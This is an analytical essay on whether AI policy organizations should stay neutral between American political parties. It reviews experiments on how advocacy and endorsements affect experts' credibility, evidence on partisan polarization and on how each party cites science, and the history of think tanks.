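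Waiting also gives a director time to see whether groups that took sides lost access, and whether their spending changed any votes. The more uncertain the director is about these questions, the more useful this information is.

The main drawback is the time required. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, discussed a large study of American lobbying between 1999 and 2002, which found policy changes on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Patience helps any group that can wait four years, but if a director expects dangerous AI sooner, waiting may leave no time to build a relationship with a party.

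Attacks by opponents also weaken the case for staying neutral now and advocating later, since that plan works only if the group still has its reputation when it decides to use it. If an AI company's allies can persuade one party that the group is partisan, the group loses that party's trust without gaining the other's help. A director who expects such a campaign has more reason to use the group's credibility now, perhaps on a single important bill.

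## Whether taking sides makes experts less believed

A director deciding whether to back a bill or a candidate needs some idea of how much credibility the group would lose. Supporters of neutrality usually assume it would lose a lot. Researchers have tried to measure the loss with experiments in which people judge an expert or a text, and only a name, a message or a sign of political allegiance varies. Most of these experiments concern scientists and none concerns AI policy, so the results apply only partly to AI policy groups.

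### The same text under another name

*Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2017) reports an experiment on policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia. The analysts read excerpts from real research by academics, think tanks and research-based advocacy groups. The excerpts covered the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income for tax purposes. Half the analysts saw the true authors. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random and left the text unchanged. The analysts rated each excerpt on a four-step scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". The difference between the two halves' ratings is the source effect, the change in how credible a text seems when only its stated author changes.

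Economists at the University of Toronto wrote one of the excerpts, and analysts rated it highly when it carried the economists' names. When analysts thought it came from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher credibility rating fell by 68%, according to Doberstein's own account in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. A 68% fall in the odds is smaller than a 68% fall in the number of analysts who find the excerpt credible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 75 analysts in 100 found it credible under the economists' names. The odds are then 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Cutting them by 68% leaves 0.96 to 1, or about 49 analysts in 100. That is about a third fewer, a large drop when only the named source has changed.

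Changing the named source could also raise a text's rating. An excerpt by the Fraser Institute, a prolific think tank on the right, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts when it was correctly attributed. Attributing it to Toronto academics nearly quadrupled its odds of a higher rating. Across all the texts, analysts gave academics the most credibility, think tanks less, and advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress the least. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated the experiment in the governments of Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, with a larger sample and more randomization, and found the same pattern. Analysts there also gave much less credibility to sources they perceived as more ideological.

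Doberstein thinks the analysts are sensible to be wary of groups whose conclusions always match their ideology, but rely too heavily on the name and accept academic work too readily. The experiments don't show AI groups how much credibility they would lose by taking sides, because an analyst may infer from a think tank's name not only a political slant but also weaker review and dependence on donors. The experiments do suggest that analysts find a think tank with no obvious slant more credible than one with a slant, but less credible than a university. CSET can put Georgetown's name on its reports, which may help it with officials as much as its rule against lobbying does. An independent institute doesn't have a university's name to use, however neutral it is.

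Ordinary citizens make similar distinctions. In early 2025, 2,546 people in Finland took part in two survey experiments. In the first, they read about a report on inflation, climate change or immigration from a university research group, a think tank or the government. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the university's report 8 points more likely to be true than the government's, and the think tank's about as likely as the government's. But they were 7.5 points less keen for the government to change its policy in response to the think tank's report. In the second, which concerned a proposal to ban demonstrations, a university's backing made the ban 4.5 points more acceptable and a think tank's backing made no difference.

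The university's advantage in believability was 13 points for inflation but only 5 to 7 points for climate change and immigration, which divide Finns more. It was also larger when the report contradicted the participant's own opinion. An academic name therefore seems to help most when the message is unwelcome, although it helps less on divisive subjects. Think tanks may have scored low partly because many in Finland have visible ties to political parties.

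### Scientists who argue for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. Some versions of the post only discussed new evidence or the risks and benefits of several policies. Others called for action on climate change in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear power plants. According to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by a member of the team, Wilson lost credibility only when he argued for nuclear power.

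The test was mild. Participants saw the post but not the interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did whether or not he argued for anything, so staying neutral would not have won them over.

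The same research group then tested when taking a policy position harms an expert's credibility. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 American adults read a newspaper opinion piece by Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson either gave only the facts, added a mild proposal such as public information signs, or added a controversial one such as compulsory flu shots. Participants then rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data without changing the conclusions.

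In the corrected figures, the call for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points, while the controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26. The controversial proposals on climate change and marijuana made no significant difference. Mild proposals did not lower his credibility on any subject, and on severe weather and climate change they made him more credible than when he gave only the facts. Readers' guesses about his motives seem to explain part of this, because they trusted him more when they thought he wanted to serve the public.

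AI groups often ask for mandates, which are closer to compulsory flu shots than to signs about hand washing. But the AI Policy Institute's survey found that most voters in both parties favor mandatory safety standards, so a testing requirement may not strike many readers as controversial. The experiments support only the conclusion that advocating some policies hurts an expert's credibility more than advocating others.

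Dutch readers found a professor slightly more credible when he advocated action, mostly because he seemed to care more. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he kept to the facts, and in the other he urged readers to remove their tiles and the government to help. Readers split slightly even on this uncontroversial subject. Those who worried about climate change trusted the advocate more than the neutral professor, and those who didn't worry trusted him less.

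Protest damages experts' credibility more than argument does, though still only slightly. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) had Americans read and rate two profiles of environmental scientists, one an activist and one not. In the first study, 491 people rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures. The difference was about 0.15 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who took part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist worse, and they also trusted the activist's field less. Because each participant saw both profiles, one after the other, the contrast may have been sharper than in ordinary life.

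*Out of the labs and into the streets* does not clearly contradict this. It found no loss of credibility when a scientist joined a protest against oil and gas drilling, but as Thürmer and colleagues point out, it compared scientists who joined the protest with scientists who endorsed it, and included no scientist who did neither. Many participants may also have missed the scientist, since only 29% of those who read about one mentioned the scientist when they described the article afterwards.

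### Scientists who endorse a candidate

The results look very different when a candidate is involved. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation among 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analyzed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

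The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63, which are large effects for a short message. Trump supporters already considered the journal less well informed than Biden supporters did, and the message made that gap three and a half times as wide. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and their trust in its impartiality didn't change significantly. Average trust in the journal's knowledge would stay level only if an audience had about eight Biden supporters for every Trump supporter, and few groups that brief Congress have an audience like that.

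The endorsement also changed behavior. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not heard of the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement did not measurably help Biden, since participants' opinions of the two candidates on the pandemic and on science barely moved.

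The experiment doesn't show how long the damage lasts, because Zhang questioned people only once. It also tested one famous journal during a pandemic, and Zhang leaves open whether other kinds of organization would suffer in the same way.

Later work on individual scientists had similar results. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. On average, people trusted politically neutral academics most, and trust fell as the posts became more partisan. A second sample of 2,000 gave the same main results.

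| Academic's posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral academic | Willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The averages combine Democrats and Republicans, who responded differently. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning academics about as much as neutral ones, and trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics to neutral ones, but trusted strong Republicans somewhat less. A group that speaks only to one party might therefore lose no trust by leaning toward that party, and might gain a little if the party is Republican.

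Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who predicted a larger loss of credibility than the experiment found. Many reported that they hesitate to share political views online. Experts may therefore somewhat overestimate the risk of speaking out, at least for mild statements.

### Why a policy and a candidate may have different costs

Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher's results using a scale that Donner proposed. At one end, a scientist reports findings. Further along, the scientist recommends a policy, and near the far end urges people to pursue it through a particular tactic, such as voting for someone. Each step depends more on the scientist's own values and less on expertise, so each gives listeners with other values more reason for doubt. A researcher who studies how AI models fail can claim special knowledge of whether a test would catch the failures, but not of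 whether a senator deserves re-election, since that also depends on taxes, abortion and foreign policy.

Party loyalty makes endorsements more damaging to a group's credibility. Americans often feel hostile toward anyone they connect with the other party, and an endorsement makes that connection explicit. A position on AI testing needn't tie a group to a party as long as politicians in both parties hold it. An endorsement may also lead people to revise their view of all the group's work, whereas they learn only one of its opinions when they hear that it favors testing.

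However, these studies are hard to compare directly, because Kotcher's team tested one invented scientist in 2014, while Zhang tested a real journal after a bitter election and during a pandemic. Alabrese and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in an additional task that separated economists' posts about politically charged research from posts that showed a party leaning. Republicans found economists less credible for sharing research that clashed with conservative views, and less credible still if the economists also signaled that they were on the left. Keeping quiet about candidates therefore doesn't fully protect the credibility of experts whose findings already sound partisan.

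Policy advocacy can also make experts less useful to governments. *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* discusses a petition that scientists signed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense plan of the 1980s. Pielke argues that the petition prevented the government from obtaining an independent expert assessment of the plan that people would accept as legitimate. This is one writer's reading of one episode, but it concerns the kind of advice that AI groups offer and did not involve a political candidate.

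### Credibility and influence

A group can be influential without being especially credible. Credibility is how much people believe a source, and influence is how much the source changes what they do. More than twenty years ago, the political scientist Andrew Rich reported a survey that asked congressional staff and journalists about American think tanks. The groups they rated most influential were not always the ones they rated most credible.

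A distrusted think tank may still be influential because, as the theory of lobbying as a subsidy suggests, allies can use its work without thinking it impartial. Ratings of influence also partly measure fame, because people tend to name the groups they hear about most. Rich's survey therefore doesn't show that losing credibility is harmless. An influential but distrusted think tank might have achieved more if its opponents had believed it.

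In several of the experiments, taking sides changed how people rated the source without measurably changing how they responded to its message. The Trump supporters who lost trust in *Nature* were not significantly less likely to accept a statement about climate change under the journal's name. The rally-going scientist in the first study by Thürmer and colleagues seemed less competent but was just as persuasive. The Dutch professor who urged people to remove their tiles gained credibility, but van Sebille and colleagues found that his readers felt no more called to act than those who had read only the facts.

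These results suggest that a group that takes sides may lose the attention of people it could still have persuaded. Trump supporters asked for fewer of the journal's articles, and Americans were less willing to read partisan academics. Similarly, a Republican aide might stop asking an AI policy group for briefings after it endorses a Democrat, and so miss a briefing the aide might have found convincing.

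### From survey participants to Congress

Most of these participants were members of the public. Officials read research differently, because they have more practice and their jobs depend on not being misled. Experts and laypeople can react in opposite ways to the same message. In *Speaking truth in power*, Bergner, Desmarais and Hird (2019) emailed members of an American advocacy group, asking them to take part in a regulatory decision. When an email cited peer-reviewed research, participation rose by about 1 percentage point among general activists and fell by 4 to 5 points among scientific experts.

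Professional training doesn't remove the effect of political labels, though. Doberstein's analysts evaluate research for a living and still reacted strongly to the names attached to it. Alabrese and colleagues tested 135 journalists from several countries, who rated Republican-leaning scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democratic-leaning scientists only 5% less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservatives showed a comparable bias against Democratic-leaning scientists.

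Canadian analysts are career civil servants who work for whichever party governs, whereas a congressional aide works for one politician and usually shares that politician's party. An aide may therefore discount a group from the other side more heavily than Doberstein's analysts did, and a friendly group hardly at all. The American experiment on bills for veterans comes closest to the congressional setting. Its nonpartisan staffer seemed to win over some legislators and its advocate did not, but the advocate was arguing for a policy and had not endorsed anyone.

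All the experiments rely on brief encounters, while an aide may deal with the same think tank for years. By then the aide has better evidence of its quality than its name, such as whether its last three memos were accurate, which should soften the effect of an endorsement. Zhang's results also suggest that surprise matters. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. A group that everyone already places on the left therefore has less trust to lose by endorsing a Democrat, while a group with a long record of neutrality has the most, and a group's first endorsement will probably reduce trust in it more than later ones.

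Even an accurate measurement of lost trust can't show how many votes a group would lose. A Republican senator may vote for or against a group's bill because of what constituents want or party leaders demand, whether or not the senator trusts the group. None of these experiments measured whether a change in trust ratings affected a decision in a legislature.

They also leave out the largest AI networks' strategy of supporting candidates in both parties. Until someone tests this, it would be a mistake to assume that the effect for such a network would be as large as the one reported in *Nature*.

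Neutral groups may lose trust when other groups make endorsements. Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement trusted American scientists in general less, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These drops were 15% to 25% as large as those for *Nature* itself. Zhang cautions that the spillover may depend on the journal's fame, since people may treat it as a representative of all science. AI safety is a much smaller field, and few voters or aides could name more than one or two of its organizations, so the spillover from the best-known group's choices to the other groups could be proportionally larger.

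## What neutrality means when the parties use experts differently

A neutral adviser promises to treat both parties alike, but that promise is harder to define when one party consults scientists more often or trusts them more. American political scientists use the term "asymmetric polarization" for differences in how the parties treat experts and evidence, and also for cases where one party has moved further from the center than the other. Scholars disagree about how far each party has moved, and the answer can depend on which measure they use.

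### Which party has moved further

The usual evidence comes from votes in Congress, scored by a system called DW-Nominate that gives similar scores to legislators who often vote together and distant scores to those who rarely do. On these scores, Republicans have moved much further than Democrats. House Republicans moved as far right in 14 years as House Democrats moved left in 45, according to Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025). Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric* notes that Senator Richard Lugar would still have been the 12th most moderate Republican senator in 2011 if he had kept the score of his first years in office, because almost every new group of Republican senators was more conservative than he was. Northern Democrats had about the same average score as in the 1970s.

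The political scientist L. J. Zigerell questions this evidence in Good Authority's *Are Republicans really driving congressional polarization?*. Members of different Congresses vote on different bills, so comparing scores based on their votes requires assumptions about how much individual legislators change over time. Two other measures connect the decades through people and events outside Congress. Adam Bonica's measure uses campaign donations. If a group gave to one legislator in 1984 and another in 1996, its donations help place both on the same scale. Michael Bailey's uses public positions, such as what legislators in different decades said about the same Supreme Court decision. Bonica's measure shows Democrats moving slightly further than Republicans since 1980, and Bailey's doesn't show a larger Republican shift either. Zigerell doesn't claim any of the three is best.

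LegBranch's *Left or Right?* (2015) points out that voting scores also depend on how votes come to be held. Lewis (2025) rejects the single left-right scale altogether in *Democrats and Republicans are not Polarized on a Left-Right Spectrum*. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, wanted to cut deficits by reforming programs such as Medicare, but Donald Trump refused to. Calling Trump further right than Romney therefore reveals little about Trump's policies.

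Studies of voters show a different pattern from votes in Congress. *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) finds "profound asymmetries" between the parties' supporters. Republicans polarized early and thoroughly on race, while most Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative on it until recently. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) divides survey respondents into two groups by opinion rather than party label, because the parties can seem to drift apart when people merely switch to the one that suits them. Between 1988 and 2024, the left-leaning group became 31.5% more socially liberal and the right-leaning group only 2.8% more conservative, according to the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards*. *The Policy Polarization of Party Activists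 in the United States* (Collitt and Highton, 2021) finds no general difference in how far the two parties' activists had moved.

These results can all be true, since Republican legislators may have moved right while Democratic voters moved left. Advisers deal mainly with legislators, and the answer for legislators depends on which measure is used.

In *Polarized by Degrees*, Grossmann and Hopkins argue that Democrats now represent people who are comfortable with the growing influence of credentialed specialists, while Republicans speak for a backlash against it. White voters with college degrees have moved toward the Democrats, and those without have moved even further toward the Republicans. *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports a survey of 31,062 adults in which the share of Republicans with high trust in scientists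 fell from 54% to 26% between 2020 and 2025, and the share of Democrats fell from 67% to 50%. An AI policy group that relies on its researchers' degrees and publications therefore starts with less trust from Republicans, even if it has never endorsed anyone.

### How each party cites science

The most detailed evidence on how policymakers use research comes from *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, which Furnas, LaPira and Wang published in *Science* in April 2025. They collected 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideology, most from between 1995 and 2021. They matched 424,199 references in these documents to a database of scientific publications.

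Both parties cited more science over time, but Democrats cited more than Republicans. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and this gap appeared in 20 of 23 scientific fields and 15 of 17 policy areas. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it made an average of 196 more citations to science in the next two-year Congress. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

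The two sides also rarely cited the same research. Only 5% to 6% of the papers had citations from both. To estimate the overlap expected if party made no difference, the researchers randomly reassigned the citations between the parties, keeping each party's total and each paper's total the same. The expected overlap was 12% to 13%. Both parties can't have cited a paper with only one citation, so the researchers also looked only at papers with two or more. In Congress, 31.1% of these had citations from both parties, compared with an expected 58.7%.

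The parties work on different issues, but that explains only part of this. The left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. The Urban Institute cited research on how a higher minimum affects income distribution, while the Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on jobs and labor supply. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. Each side could have cited its papers accurately and still given readers only part of the relevant evidence.

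Furnas and colleagues do not conclude that Democrats simply take evidence more seriously, because politicians can cite a paper to support a decision they have already made. Republicans may also use kinds of evidence that are missing from the data, although a preliminary check found no sign that they rely more on hearing witnesses from outside universities and research. American scientists mostly vote Democratic, so they may study more of the subjects that Democrats want to legislate on. *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study which found that published social science has leaned left for more than six decades.

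The parties differ much more in how often they cite research than in how prominent that research is. Of the papers that only Democratic committees cited, 48% were in the top 5% of their field and year by scientific citations, compared with 44% of those that only Republican committees cited.

Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, lobbyists and political journalists. In this group, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce accurate and unbiased knowledge, while 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely. Most of these Republicans were not hostile to scientists, but few would accept a claim just because a scientist made it. An adviser on AI policy who shows them how a test works and where it fails will probably do better than one who cites a consensus.

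### Which research both parties use

Furnas and colleagues left out centrist, bipartisan and nonideological think tanks, which are the kind of organization a neutral AI adviser tries to be. The fivefold gap is based on groups that lean left or right, so it can't show whether Republicans and Democrats differ in how they use neutral advice.

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, a working paper by Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), partly fills this gap. It maps about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021, covers 231 think tanks, and classifies 104 of them as nonideological. Congressional committees favored think tanks aligned with the party in control. In the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 51% higher under Democratic control, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. For nonideological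 think tanks, the odds were about 13% higher under Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. The Senate showed no significant difference for nonideological think tanks either.

This is the best evidence so far that neutral institutes can reach both parties in Congress, even though the parties treat science differently. However, it covers citations, not decisions, and the data end before ChatGPT's release. Where possible, Kim and colleagues classified think tanks by the positions they had taken on bills, and labeled those between the two parties "nonideological." A think tank could therefore argue for particular bills and still count as nonideological, so the result supports neutrality between the parties more than silence about policy.

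Nonideological institutes such as RAND also connect the two sides. Left-leaning think tanks cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and they became more insular over time. Right-leaning think tanks cited each other more than twice as often as they cited the left, with no clear trend toward insularity. When both the citing and cited documents drew on science, think tanks on each side cited fewer allies. They turned mostly to nonideological institutes rather than to their opponents. Kim and colleagues can't tell whether science reduces division or whether less divisive subjects attract more science.

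Republican committees and right-leaning think tanks cite less science, but insularity has grown mainly among left-leaning think tanks. Anyone who looked at only one of these measures could misjudge the parties' openness to evidence.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that papers that both sides cited made up 6.7% of the total, compared with an expected 14.1%. These papers tended to be older and much more prominent among scientists, and were less likely to be preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Both parties cited some of the same economists on tax policy, as Furnas explained in Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, but they shared little research on race, gender or climate.

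Overlap was especially low in computer science, at only 20% to 25% of what chance would produce. The field covers much more than AI, and few committees were discussing frontier models during those years. Still, AI advisers work with the kind of research that the parties seldom share. Much of it is recent and appears first as preprints, and companies may have replaced a model by the time a finding about it is well established.

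Think tank documents that cited shared papers (those cited by both parties) received 37% more citations in other policy documents, after adjustments for subject, year and think tank. The difference was 65% for think tanks on the right and 26% for those on the left. An AI group might therefore gain readers by building on research that both sides already accept. But the study is descriptive, and citing shared papers may simply be a sign of better or more useful work.

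### How party-aligned think tanks displaced neutral advisers

Congress once relied more on neutral analysts. E. J. Fagan, a political scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, describes what changed in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, an interview with Grossmann (2024). In the 1970s, Presidents Nixon and Ford read the same conservative magazines as the founders of the Heritage Foundation, but they took their policy options from neutral experts and often ended up with moderate measures, such as creating the Environmental Protection Agency.

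Heritage began in 1973 as an alternative to this kind of advice. Its founders were angry that the American Enterprise Institute, then the leading conservative think tank, had published a study of subsidies for supersonic aircraft about a week after Congress voted on them. The institute's president replied that he hadn't been trying to influence the vote. Heritage timed its research so that legislators could use it, and lobbied them with the results. Progressives later built similar organizations, including the Center for American Progress in 2003.

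In 1995, after winning control of Congress, Republicans cut the institution's own sources of expertise. They reduced the budgets of the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Government Accountability Office and committee staffs, and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology. Heritage had prepared the argument for such cuts in a late-1980s book, which said that Congress had become too powerful compared with the president. Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in 1995, wrote the foreword. Fagan suspects another motive, that Republicans expected neutral analysts to give unwelcome answers about plans such as welfare reform and preferred to hear from think tanks that agreed with them.

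Hearing records fit this account. In LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, Fagan compared how often witnesses came from the six largest party-aligned think tanks, three on each side, and from Congress's own analytical offices. The two trends mirrored each other. Testimony from the think tanks jumped when Congress cut its analysts, partly subsided, then rose again from the mid-2000s as Congress cut the offices further. Committees also called these think tanks more often on issues that divided the parties.

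*Elite Polarization and Partisan Think Tanks* (Fagan, 2022) compared polarization in Congress with partisan think tanks' testimony, newspaper citations and revenue between 1973 and 2016. These measures tracked polarization so closely that, taken literally, the results would make think tanks its only cause, which Fagan considers obviously false. He concludes that think tanks were probably a means by which other forces, such as ideological donors and interest groups, turned their preferences into policy. He still believes American politics would be less polarized without think tanks.

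If Fagan is right about 1995, Congress's analysts lost influence because the majority no longer wanted their answers, and they could hardly have prevented this by being more careful about neutrality. An AI institute could lose its audience in the same way. Its one advantage is that party-aligned think tanks, Fagan found, had paid little attention to science and technology, one of the less polarized areas. These think tanks may pay more attention now that AI is a campaign issue, but of the four think tanks in his book, only Heritage quickly changed its work to follow Congress's agenda.

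Fagan doesn't object to think tanks that work with one party as long as their facts are sound. He compared think tanks' factual claims with those of nonpartisan institutions such as the CBO. Heritage and the Center for American Progress departed from those institutions in nearly every case. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive group, never did, although it added its own opinion about who would suffer from a policy. The American Enterprise Institute had a mixed record. A think tank's party alignment is therefore separate from its accuracy, much as Andrew Rich's survey found that influence is separate from credibility.

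### Three meanings of neutrality

A group that calls itself neutral may mean that it keeps an equal distance from both parties, applies the same standard to both, or gives both equal access to its help. These meanings are easy to confuse while the parties behave similarly, but they lead to different decisions when one party does much worse by the group's criteria.

Suppose an AI institute publishes a scorecard of how members of Congress from parties A and B voted on four proposals. The figures are invented.

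| Proposal | Party A in favor | Party B in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models before release | 80% | 30% |
| Report serious AI accidents | 80% | 40% |
| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | 70% | 40% |
| Audit hiring software for bias | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 80% | 30% |

#### Equal distance

An institute that wants to stay equally far from both parties can't publish this table as it is. It could look for other votes until the averages are closer, or leave out the scores and say that both parties need to do more. That would be true, but readers would not learn that one party supports these proposals far more than the other.

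Critics call this false balance. The Nation's *The Beltway Continues to Ignore GOP Radicalism* accused two Politico journalists of it for blaming both parties for polarization, although the scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein had argued that Republicans were mainly responsible. Brookings' *Republicans Slide Right* likewise argued that the parties were not equally to blame. But this charge also needs evidence, and Mann's strongest was the voting scores that Zigerell questions. On Bonica's measure, it would be fair to say both parties had moved.

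Equal distance also lets a party change the institute's advice by changing its own position. Suppose a testing rule's strictness can range from 0 to 100, and Party A wants 80 while Party B wants 40. An institute in the middle recommends 60. If Party B moves to 10, the institute lowers its recommendation to 45, which rewards Party B for moving even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

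Equal distance from the parties makes sense on some questions. For example, how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in risk is partly a question of values, and AI researchers have no special authority to answer it. An institute can describe the choice and leave it to the parties. But whether a test detects a dangerous capability is a factual question, and the correct answer needn't lie between the parties' positions.

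#### The same standard

To apply the same standard to each party, the institute has to choose its criteria before it knows how the parties will do, explain them, and publish the result even if it is as lopsided as the scores of 80 and 30. Fagan compared think tanks this way, criticizing one organization on each side and clearing another on the left.

The weak point is the choice of which votes to score. If the institute replaces the vote on hiring software with one on restricting exports of AI chips, which 50% of Party A and 90% of Party B supported, Party A's average becomes 70 and Party B's becomes 50. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 20, although no politician has changed a vote. Testing the scores by leaving out any one of the original four votes would not have revealed this, because the gap would still have been at least 40 points. Such a test can't detect bias in a list that omits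 a whole subject on which the lower-scoring party does well.

Neither list is automatically fair. An institute that works on catastrophic risks has a good reason to exclude hiring software and perhaps to include chip exports, while one that works on civil rights has a good reason to do the reverse. The choice becomes suspect if the institute makes it after seeing the scores. The institute can reduce the problem by publishing the list before the votes take place, asking people from both parties what is missing, and reporting each vote separately so that readers can calculate their own averages.

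A standard can also favor one party without anyone intending it. Suppose the institute scored committees by how often they cite published research. The figures from Furnas and colleagues suggest that Democratic committees would score much higher. Some of their lead might reflect greater respect for evidence, and some might come from scientists' choice of subjects. The institute would do better to check whether the committees' factual claims about AI are correct, which takes more work but measures what the institute cares about.

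The institute may lose Party B's trust even if its scorecard is careful, much as the economists in the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues lost credibility with Republicans over unwelcome research. A charity that publishes scores near an election also has a legal reason to be careful, because its voter guides must not favor a candidate.

#### Equal access

An institute that promises equal access would show both parties the criteria and draft scores, and give them the same time to correct mistakes. It would also brief any member who asked, including those with the lowest scores. It could still judge both parties by the same standard and publish the results, even if one party scored much worse.

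Offering both parties equal help doesn't ensure that both use it. If members of Party A ask for 40 briefings after the scorecard appears and members of Party B ask for 10, the institute will give four-fifths of its briefings to one party. Refusing 30 of Party A's requests would make the numbers equal, but it would withhold help from the legislators who most want it. A better response is to keep inviting Party B and to publish the offers as well as the meetings, since outsiders who count only meetings will think the institute has taken a side.

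An institute can also give both parties equal access but unequal advice. It might emphasize chip exports to one office and whistleblowers to another, which is reasonable if both briefings are accurate. But if it tells one party that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and the other that it is remote, it has misled at least one of them. A simple precaution is to write each briefing as if the two offices will compare notes.

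Of the three, equal distance is the hardest to defend as a general rule, because it requires the institute to adjust its findings to the parties. A neutral adviser can more reasonably promise the same standard for factual claims and equal access to its staff. It can also avoid some of the conflict by scoring bills instead of politicians. For each AI bill, it could ask whether the required tests measure the relevant danger, who would carry them out and what happens if a model fails. Party B's bills might still do worse, but its members would get a list of faults they could fix, which is more useful to them than a ranking. An advocacy group has less reason to avoid scoring politicians, since it openly wants them to change their votes.

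## Whether neutrality survives once an issue belongs to a party

An AI institute can brief both parties, publish its criteria and endorse nobody, and Republican offices may still stop answering its emails. This can happen if AI safety becomes party-coded, meaning that politicians and voters associate it with a single party. Legislators in the other party then have a reason to avoid the subject no matter who raises it, because supporting action looks disloyal.

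### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Early AI bills in American state legislatures often passed with votes from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied bills from 2019 to 2022 to find out why only some divided the parties. They identify four possible triggers of a party fight: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders get involved, and which policy area the issue falls into.

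A 2019 Idaho bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial shows how the definition of a problem can affect support for a bill. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied that the problem existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias and kept one that opened it to public inspection. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

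In Illinois, Republican support for rules on AI in hiring varied with the policy tool. A 2019 law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. It passed easily with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment contained no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

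Stakeholders can make regulation acceptable to a party that usually resists it. A trade association of bail insurers helped write the Idaho bill, because its members lose business when courts release people without bail. Republicans were hearing from an established industry that, unusually, wanted regulation. Academics can be acceptable to both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives are more likely to provoke one side.

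The policy area matters because some areas already divide the parties. A bill on police software, for example, can revive old arguments about policing. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a friendlier area "subsystem shopping". In Idaho, a witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because the bill was now about how the government uses AI.

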